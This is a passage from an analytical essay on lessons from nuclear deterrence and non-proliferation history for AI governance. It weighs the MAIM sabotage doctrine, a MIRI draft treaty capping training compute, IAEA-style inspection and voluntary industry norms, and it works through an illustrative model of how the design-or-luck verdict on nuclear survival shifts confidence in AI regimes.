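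Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even if the rival kept going. Threats could push it towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection, and a refusal to negotiate could reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they come from obstruction and better information, not deterrence. Their claim that MAIM deters depends on their judgment that a state wouldn't pursue dominance regardless of the consequences once it expected such a strong response. To deter the state, the expected response has to include more than the loss of the project, which brings back the risk of a wider war.

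Nuclear weapons would make that risk hard to accept. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter China from sabotaging American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja appeal to much the same policy when they argue that vague threats work. That makes the objection hard for them to dismiss, because if fear of nuclear retaliation protects the American power grid, it should give some protection to American data centres too. That protection should grow as the data centres become more expensive and important.

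Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that China will then act forcefully enough to delay the American project by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that threats and attacks would slow AI development. The estimate is rough, and raising all three figures to 80 percent would double it. Delaney treats it as a separate question whether the resulting standoff would last long enough for anyone to develop superintelligence safely.

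The critics disagree about how suddenly the danger would arise. Arnold worries that a breakthrough might come too fast to detect. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment offers one country absolute power. MAIM fits best between these possibilities, where AI improves itself fast enough to create a dangerous lead but slowly enough for foreign intelligence agencies to notice. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably meet both conditions. That may be the most likely case, but the nuclear record offers no evidence about it, because nuclear weapons don't improve themselves.

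### What the success of MAD can lend to MAIM

Proponents of deterrence by sabotage have described its connection to MAD in different ways. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly had given way to the stability of MAD and that a parallel dynamic might soon develop for AI. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel "pedagogical" and based their case on features of AI itself: the stakes, the vulnerability of data centres and the likelihood that governments would notice.

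This is the better argument, and it answers the complaint that MAIM fails to copy MAD. But if the comparison only helps explain MAIM, and MAIM works by a different mechanism, the absence of nuclear war is little evidence of how well MAIM will work. In the op-ed's version, the absence of nuclear war would support MAIM, but then the differences in the table count against MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja still use the nuclear record to argue that objections based on MAD's assumptions are unhelpful. They list those assumptions as rationality, a secure second strike and overwhelming arsenals, and say MAD "succeeded" even though reality strained them. This argument has some merit. China had a small and vulnerable arsenal for decades, and the leaders of 1962 acted on badly mistaken information. Anyone who thinks deterrence can work only when every textbook condition holds has to explain why no nuclear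 war followed.

Yet nuclear deterrence may have survived these strains because it can tolerate a good deal of irrationality and vulnerability. Or the strained assumptions may have created serious danger and the world was lucky, as the luck verdict would lead us to expect. The years without nuclear war do little to decide between these explanations, and they can't show which assumptions mattered. At most, they show that the assumptions that failed weren't essential under the conditions nuclear deterrence has faced. They don't show whether deterrence by sabotage of AI projects could work if those assumptions never held.

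MAIM does have one advantage over MAD that doesn't depend on this argument. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to last only for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify. If it lasted five years, a 13 percent annual risk of failure would give it about the same chance of survival, 49 percent, as a 1 percent annual risk over 71 years. A short-lived arrangement can therefore have a much higher annual risk than nuclear deterrence without being more likely to fail overall.

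But those few years would be unusually dangerous, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a lasting monopoly. Most of the risk in the nuclear era may have come from a few crises, and MAIM would operate entirely under conditions closer to those of October 1962 than to an ordinary year of the Cold War. The closest nuclear parallel is the period before MAD, when one country was ahead and its rivals had to decide how to respond.

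### Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes

Several states have tried to stop a rival from acquiring nuclear weapons by sabotage or bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear efforts, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet. This precedent is closer to MAIM than MAD is, because the attacker acts before the weapon exists. It also offers several cases with different outcomes.

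In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the raid had mixed results, though many people had regarded it as a clear success. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but the attack also prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

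Syria is the best case for prevention. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that American intelligence identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site, and there is no public evidence that it built another. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, and many analysts think this silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. That supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage can work without public attribution, though Assad almost certainly knew who was responsible. It is harder to say how long the effect would have lasted, because Syria fell into civil war four years later.

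Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz and was discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), judged the evidence of serious damage inconclusive and suggested that the worm may have benefited Iran on balance. Other analysts think it usefully delayed Iran's program.

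Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The American targets included Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. So the strikes destroyed equipment but also left the outside world knowing much less about what remained. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were in open conflict again.

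These cases suggest that attacks can delay a project, and that the target may respond by hiding or protecting whatever it rebuilds. Delay is more useful to MAIM than to a policy of permanent prevention, because MAIM only has to work for some years. But if each attack delayed an AI project by one to two years, as the Pentagon estimated for Iran's nuclear program, a five-year standoff could require three to five attacks, and the rival would learn from each one. AI developers also keep their knowledge, and perhaps copies of their models, even if an attack destroys a building.

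The record of deterrence looks worse than the record of delay. Syria built its reactor despite knowing that Osirak had been bombed, and Iran went on enriching after the raid on Syria. In both cases the threat failed to deter, and an attack followed. But this sample is biased, because a government that dropped its nuclear plans for fear of an air raid would not appear in a list of attacks. The true record of deterrence is therefore probably better than these cases suggest.

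The targets were also much weaker than the United States or China. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and none could match its attackers' conventional strength. Governments held back when they considered attacking a great power's programme. Kennedy's administration considered action against China's nuclear programme, a precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, and sounded out the Soviet Union in 1963. It took no action, and China tested a bomb the following year. In 1969, during the Sino-Soviet border conflict, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

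The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly after Hiroshima. Its spies obtained details of the American design, and its scientists tested a close copy in 1949. It didn't bomb American laboratories, which it had little means of reaching. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing an AI model could count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals. That is a very loose use of the term, since theft leaves the leader's project running and puts a second dangerous system in the world. But the forecast that a trailing power would try theft first fits the Soviet precedent well. Theft would also cost less than an airstrike and carry less risk of war.

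Supporters of MAIM can answer that the comparison understates the motive for sabotage. Neither Washington in 1963 nor Moscow in 1969 thought that a Chinese bomb would mean permanent subjection, and a government that believed this about superintelligence might take risks that Kennedy refused. Norms could change too. Wildeford and Delaney observed that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This weakens the idea that data centres are off limits in wartime, but striking a nuclear-armed rival at home in peacetime would be a much more serious step.

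### Resilience instead of sabotage

Much of the recent work at RAND takes a different lesson from the Cold War. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collected papers on what might destabilize a race between the United States and China. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever the pace of AI progress, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The strategy's name recalls the nuclear policy of riding out an attack before responding.

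Mazarr suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, stay close enough to the AI frontier not to panic, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, and preserve the ability to retaliate by other means. He concedes that the promises would not be enough on their own because the two governments trust each other so little.

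This relies on the part of MAD that made waiting safe, so it has a better claim to the nuclear precedent than MAIM does. The claim holds only if a state that falls behind in AI can still defend itself. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might allow its owner to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney considers that difficult even for an early superintelligence, because commanders can isolate their launch systems from outside networks and dozens of warheads might survive any attempt to disable the arsenal. If he is right, a government could tolerate considerable uncertainty about a rival's research, as Soviet commanders could tolerate a doubtful satellite warning. Otherwise, resilience might only delay defeat, and governments would again feel pressure to act early.

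The two strategies also interfere with each other. An American government that followed the RAND advice would harden its data centres to remove the temptation to attack them. Under MAIM, hardening combined with a refusal to negotiate signals belligerent intent, and could lead China to strike before the hardening was complete.

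## What do treaty, agency and norm-based AI proposals take from nuclear history?

Many AI proposals borrow from the treaties, inspectors and norms that developed alongside nuclear deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and sorts them into four groups: early attempts to control a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

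Critics of such work point out that AI is general-purpose software, that private companies develop most of it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely similar. It can provide terms for describing strategic competition and warnings about approaches that failed. It can also make a radical proposal easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally radical nuclear proposals seriously. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

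Hatz is right, but the success of an idea borrowed from nuclear history carries over to AI only if the cause of that success also applies to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, makes a similar point about its own precedents, which it says show that governments can adopt such measures but not that the measures will achieve their aim.

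### Nine nuclear states

Governments created the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and only nine states have them today. This success is separate from the absence of nuclear war, because a war could have broken out with only nine nuclear states and might have been avoided with thirty.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons surprised most forecasters. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud describes in *Asterisk* the secret study behind this warning, in which McNamara named eight states that might acquire the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six.

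Robichaud gives four reasons why the others held back. The superpowers protected allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions. Exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment, especially after India's test in 1974. Sanctions and the threat of force made a secret programme riskier. Most governments also came to accept a norm against acquiring the bomb, which he thinks may have mattered most. McNamara's list supports the first reason fairly well, because Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies and only Sweden abstained without a formal guarantee.

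This record is better evidence for design than the absence of nuclear war is. It contains dozens of separate national decisions, including some to pursue nuclear weapons, so scholars can compare states that had a security guarantee with states that did not. But luck helped too. Under the basic agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors saw only what a state chose to declare, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War. That discovery was lucky by Pelopidas's definition, since routine inspection had not produced it.

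The NPT's record also looks worse by the standard an AI treaty would have to meet. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built their first weapons after the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and the world has survived this. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence built outside their agreement comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Four new nuclear states in 58 years is about 7 percent a year. If states broke out of an AI halt at that rate, the halt would have a one in four chance of lasting twenty years. The comparison is rough, because three of the four had not joined the NPT when they built their weapons, and Scher and colleagues want much stronger enforcement. Still, a treaty against superintelligence would have to do far better than the NPT has.

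### A treaty to halt development

Proposals to cap or halt AI development rely on verified arms control, the part of the institutional explanation in which states accept a numerical limit on something outsiders can count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the far more detailed MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

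The draft limits training runs, the computations that create or modify a model, by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban new runs above 10^24 operations and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers have already passed the proposed ceiling, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington naval treaty of 1922, under which the great navies scrapped dozens of ships, as a precedent for this kind of limit. That treaty collapsed in the 1930s, which makes it a good example of their caveat as well.

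To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work operators reported to check what the declared chips were doing. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites, and interviews and whistleblower rewards could help uncover forbidden research.

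Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Their figures for 16 chips imply that a hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach the banned level in about twelve days. But they set the ban below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, which would give informers and intelligence agencies time to notice it.

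If a state broke the agreement, the others would begin with dispute resolution, diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, they could take "Protective Actions" to disrupt the project. One purpose of gathering chips in known places is to make them easier to disable. The treaty therefore ultimately depends on much the same threat as MAIM, but its redlines come earlier and are easier to monitor, as MIRI's essay on MAIM recommended.

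The coalition's executive council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any positive decision. So the council could act against a smaller state but hardly against either founder. Each country would have to watch the other through its own intelligence services and, in the worst case, act alone.

Nuclear arms control could focus on materials that were scarce and countable. Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly, but a state still needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium. AI chips have a similar bottleneck. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argued that focusing on such hardware might make AI verification no harder than nuclear tasks that inspectors have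 already managed.

But each chip can achieve more every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run below the lower threshold could match what now takes 10^24 operations, and sixteen undeclared chips could do the work in a week.

The draft would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret unless the government released it. But nuclear controls could still work after knowledge leaked, because nuclear material remained hard to get. Leaked knowledge about AI training would reduce how much hardware a violator needs, so the limits on chips would work only as long as that knowledge stayed secret.

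Delay would also make enforcement harder. The draft focuses on stopping people from creating new models, partly because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing ones could do little to advance superintelligence. That judgment already looks dated. If existing models can do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors must also monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

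### International ownership or inspection

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, was the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). It would have given an international authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a much smaller role. States keep their own nuclear plants, and its inspectors check that the material stays in peaceful use.

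International ownership and IAEA inspection both rely on institutions, but ownership makes cheating easier to recognize. If only an international authority may enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have to decide whether a state is using a lawful plant for an unlawful purpose. Robichaud notes that a state can obey all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

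The 1946 idea has a few supporters in AI governance. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revived it in a 2024 article that Hatz discusses. Scher and colleagues would leave chips in private hands but keep some of the advantage of ownership, because any large undeclared cluster would violate their proposed agreement, whatever its use.

In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND studied why the Baruch Plan failed and the NPT succeeded. As Hatz summarizes their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. The NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting further spread. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and how they would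 benefit from collective restraint.

A fairer version of the Baruch Plan might also have failed. Robichaud quotes Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, who was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also blame excessive secrecy and domestic politics for the plan's failure, and warn that support for radical schemes of control can be weak and cynical. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* says the haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. So a shared interest in restraint probably matters more than fair terms, though unfair terms can prevent that interest from forming.

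The dates fit this account of the NPT. Serious negotiations began in 1965, after the Cuban missile crisis and while both superpowers were building forces that could survive an attack. But the treaty mainly restrained other states, and the superpowers still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them at the end of the Cold War. The MIRI draft would require the two leaders in AI to stop their own programmes, so the NPT's success is a poor precedent for it.

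Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" is closer to the original treaty. A limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow agreed norms for its use, and share the benefits with others. The nuclear precedent more strongly supports this bargain, in which the leading states give up less. But the bargain would do little if the main danger came from those states' own systems.

Other proposals would model an AI agency on the IAEA, as OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Robichaud doubts that AI inspectors could do the same job, because the IAEA knows which activities bring a state closer to a weapon, and experts have no comparable agreement about AI.

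Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear technology, while the same AI system might help one user find a drug and another make a neurotoxin. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* disagrees about nuclear technology, arguing that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line was, and that the thresholds came out of long political and technical negotiations. The long quarrel over Iranian enrichment supports this view. But nuclear negotiators could at least measure something relevant, such as how highly a state had enriched its uranium. The number of operations in a training run is a much poorer guide, for the reasons Arnold gave in his criticism of MAIM.

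Nuclear inspectors also had few builders to watch, but Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments only two. Once a company releases a model openly, anyone can copy it, whereas every new bomb needs more fissile material. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Frontier training fits this description for now because it requires large data centres, but the open models that follow it do not.

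Finally, nuclear tests showed other governments when they had misjudged a rival. In a 1949 report, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. Within months, American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test. A company can train a powerful AI model without leaving such a trace, so outsiders might not learn what the model can do unless the company lets them examine it.

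### Norms and voluntary restraint

Proposals for voluntary restraint on AI need something that would lead states to hold back, like the taboo against using nuclear weapons or the norm against acquiring them. Both norms drew on the horrors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and took decades to form. Latin American governments agreed on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, which assured each state that its neighbours were also abstaining. Cuba was the last of the region's 33 states to sign, in 1995.

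Norms can form without a catastrophe. In 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers may restrain themselves when they are unsure they can contain a new hazard. But most of those researchers worked in universities and had much less to lose from a delay than an AI company with investors and rivals would.

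Several steps towards restraint followed in 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July but created no legal duty. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman pledged OpenAI would match that commitment. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but the post does not commit xAI to any of the proposals.

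Later that month, on 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The next exchange is due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). This commits the two governments to talk, but it doesn't limit what either may build. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two sides had not fully agreed even on how to describe the subject. The dialogue could help them develop the shared understanding that Boudreaux and colleagues consider necessary, but it isn't evidence that they already have one.

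On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). As of early October, neither the accord nor the dialogue had limited how powerful a model anyone may train.

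These steps are weak, but so was the NPT at first. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. Governments strengthened it over three decades in response to India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. AI evaluators and auditors could also gain stronger powers after a serious incident. They might provide some of the visibility that nuclear tests once did, if the companies let them report what they find. But the nuclear regime's supporters had thirty years to learn from its failures, and could tolerate a few.

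Klyman and Piliero prefer norms to controls on the technology itself, because governments can agree on how to behave even when they can't keep a capability from spreading. They cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, but within three years American officials accused China of breaking it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, another of their examples, is more encouraging. It restrained dangerous manoeuvres that each navy could see the other make, and neither lost much by complying.

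Restraint requires a greater sacrifice in AI than in nuclear weapons. Most states give up little by not having nuclear weapons, which they don't plan to use and would find expensive to build, but an AI company that slows down may lose customers and investors straight away. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also argues that AI's strategic value increases continuously, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. Small advances in AI therefore bring some benefit and are hard to rule out with a norm. Everyone would recognize the first use of a nuclear weapon as a breach of the taboo, but a developer could pass a norm of caution in small steps, much as a state could approach MAIM's redline.

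## How far should the verdict on nuclear survival move confidence in an AI regime?

People draw two opposite conclusions about AI from the nuclear record. On the design reading, governments that deeply distrusted each other deliberately built a regime around the most destructive weapons in history. It has held for about seventy years, through severe crises, changes of leadership and the collapse of one of the superpowers. On this view, governments that want an AI regime have a precedent that didn't exist in 1945, and it shows that rivals can build a regime that lasts.

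In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States and its allies should keep a lead in AI and use it to enforce safety norms on everyone else. They had handled nuclear weapons this way, he wrote, and it was "the only path that's been shown to work". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes his forecast as reportedly influential in American policy circles. Maness draws the same inference from nuclear history in the title of his 2026 paper, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*.

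On the luck reading, nuclear safeguards failed repeatedly, and circumstances nobody controlled kept the failures from becoming a war. An AI regime modeled on the nuclear one would run the same risk with no assurance of the same result, so it deserves little trust.

"AGI realism" is the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of cognitive work, is a matter of national security in which the United States must lead. Some critics of this view call nuclear deterrence as much a matter of luck as strategy. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarized in Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), also warns that comparing AI with nuclear weapons makes nuclear control look too successful. The Russian version, Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, adds that these successes are still in dispute and far from final.

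The critics of AGI realism would replace an arms race with non-proliferation and international safeguards, which also come from nuclear history. They attribute nuclear survival to luck when judging deterrence, but not when judging institutions. This is reasonable, but it means that luck doesn't count equally against every AI regime. Both readings also assume that lessons from the nuclear case apply to AI.

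### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how much depends on transfer. Its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything. Suppose someone would be 80 percent confident that an AI regime will hold if a deliberate cause kept the nuclear peace and that cause also operates in the AI regime. Otherwise, she would be 40 percent confident. If *d* is the probability that the nuclear cause was real, and *t* is the probability that a real cause would transfer, then

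confidence = 40% + (40% × *d* × *t*).

With a 50 percent chance of transfer and an 80 percent belief in design, her confidence is 56 percent. If new archival evidence leads her to cut her belief in design to 30 percent, her confidence falls to 46 percent. With a 10 percent chance of transfer, the same change in belief lowers her confidence from 43 to 41 percent.

The verdict on nuclear survival therefore matters only to the extent that lessons from nuclear weapons apply to AI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Anyone who agrees because the two technologies are too different has little reason, when judging an AI regime, to care whether design or luck prevented nuclear war in 1962.

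Besides removing a source of support, the luck verdict could lower the 40 percent, because near misses reveal ways of failing that an AI regime might share. If false alarms and hasty decisions nearly defeated the nuclear safeguards, they could defeat any regime that relies on warnings and worried officials. Failures may also transfer more easily than successes, because deterrence works only if several conditions hold together, while one frightened government with an ambiguous report may be enough to break it.

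The table shows what happens if confidence is lower than 40 percent whenever the luck verdict is true.

| Confidence if the luck verdict is true | Chance of transfer | Belief in design at 80% | Belief in design at 30% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 56% | 46% | 10 points |
| 40% | 10% | 43% | 41% | 2 points |
| 30% | 50% | 54% | 39% | 15 points |
| 30% | 10% | 41% | 34% | 7 points |
| 20% | 50% | 52% | 32% | 20 points |
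| 20% | 10% | 39% | 27% | 12 points |

The verdict on nuclear survival matters even if the cause of that survival is unlikely to transfer to AI, because nuclear and AI regimes share failure modes. If there were no chance of transfer, confidence in an AI regime would still fall by 5 points in the middle case and 10 in the most pessimistic one.

This adjustment is easy to overdo, because someone who lowers her confidence once for the near misses and again for the luck verdict may count the same evidence twice. The near misses happened whichever verdict is correct, and anyone who knew about them should already have allowed for them in choosing the 40 percent. The luck verdict adds only the claim that something other than the safeguards kept them from escalating.

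The model also treats design as a single cause, but an AI regime usually copies only one of the causes that design includes. When the robust-or-lucky calculation gave an 80 percent chance that the nuclear system was robust, deterrence accounted for just under 20 percent. With *d* at 20 percent and an even chance of transfer, the precedent raises confidence in a sabotage regime from 40 to 44 percent, so losing the precedent altogether would lower confidence by only four points. A defender who thinks deterrence, norms and institutions worked together can use a higher figure for *d*, but must then show that the whole combination transfers.

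### Four verdicts and three regimes

The table compares what each explanation of nuclear survival implies for the three kinds of AI regime.

| What kept the peace | Sabotage-based deterrence | Treaty with inspection | Industry norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Some support, since fear can restrain governments, but MAIM uses a different threat | Some support, if members can punish a breach | Little support, since firms can't threaten one another as states do |
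| Norms | Some evidence against, since attacking a rival's projects may itself break a norm | Support, if governments come to see the banned projects as illegitimate | The most support, though commercial pressure is a new obstacle |
| Institutions | Support for agreed redlines and communication, but not for the threat | The most support, if inspectors can measure what matters | Support for outside auditors more than for promises |
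| Fortune | The clearest warning, because governments must act early on uncertain evidence | A milder warning, because members may have time to correct mistakes | Loss of the precedent, but fewer shared failure modes |

If deterrence kept the peace, fear can restrain even bitter rivals. That should raise confidence in any regime with a credible penalty, including a treaty. It should raise confidence in MAIM less than the name's similarity to mutual assured destruction suggests, because MAIM's threat works very differently from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

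It also matters which theory of deterrence was right. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, contrasts two. In one, rivals who repeatedly face the same choice learn that restraint benefits them, and their relations stabilize. The other comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but either can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and Kluth thinks his theory fits the AI race better.

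If Schelling's theory explains the nuclear peace, design and luck are hard to separate. Leaders would have deliberately used the risk of losing control, and their threats would have worked because that risk was real. Someone could then fully accept that deterrence kept the peace and still refuse to copy that regime for AI.

The norms verdict is a problem for MAIM because Tannenwald's taboo held leaders back, whereas MAIM needs governments to regard sabotage of a rival's AI project as legitimate. Strong norms of restraint might make the threat of sabotage hard to believe. The same verdict is encouraging for companies that want to hold one another to shared practices, but practices that look safe can have perverse effects. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

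If institutions were the main reason nuclear war was avoided, the risk should be rising now, because those institutions are weakening. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that this year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed document and that nuclear states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. It also expresses doubt that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era can work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. For AI, crediting institutions with nuclear survival favours treaties with inspection, but it also implies that such treaties protect only as long as governments maintain them.

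Institutions also need some trust to begin with. Hatz reviews Ding's history of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. AI companies and governments would face the same problem if they tried to share methods for controlling advanced models.

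If nuclear survival was luck, each AI regime loses whatever support it drew from the nuclear precedent, but some regimes share more of nuclear deterrence's failure modes than others. MAIM shares the most, because it would require states to act early on doubtful evidence. A treaty could fail more slowly, through an undeclared chip cluster, a dispute over inspections and perhaps months of argument. Industry norms put no forces on alert, and their main weaknesses, competition and the lack of enforcement, would be just as serious if nuclear survival had been entirely by design.

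### Conditions for transfer

Whether a cause of nuclear survival carries over to AI depends mostly on four conditions: identifiable actors who fear loss, conduct that others can observe, time to respond, and a technology that does not act by itself. MAD met all four reasonably well, though never perfectly.

A few governments control nuclear weapons, and each has cities to lose. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a foreign government may have to threaten one actor to influence another. MAIM also requires decision-makers to believe already that pressing ahead could bring sabotage or a wider war, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. They recall a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

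Fear can also push leaders to race rather than show restraint. Kluth quotes President Trump: "Whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes this may fear coming second more than any penalty for racing.

Observing a rival's conduct is already difficult, for the reasons Arnold gave, and will probably become more so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better chips and training across many sites will eventually allow developers to advance beyond today's frontier without huge data centres. A regime that can monitor what it needs to this year might therefore miss much of it in five years. Hickey's study of the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, which Hatz also reviews, offers a partial remedy. Hickey recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors have something definite to check.

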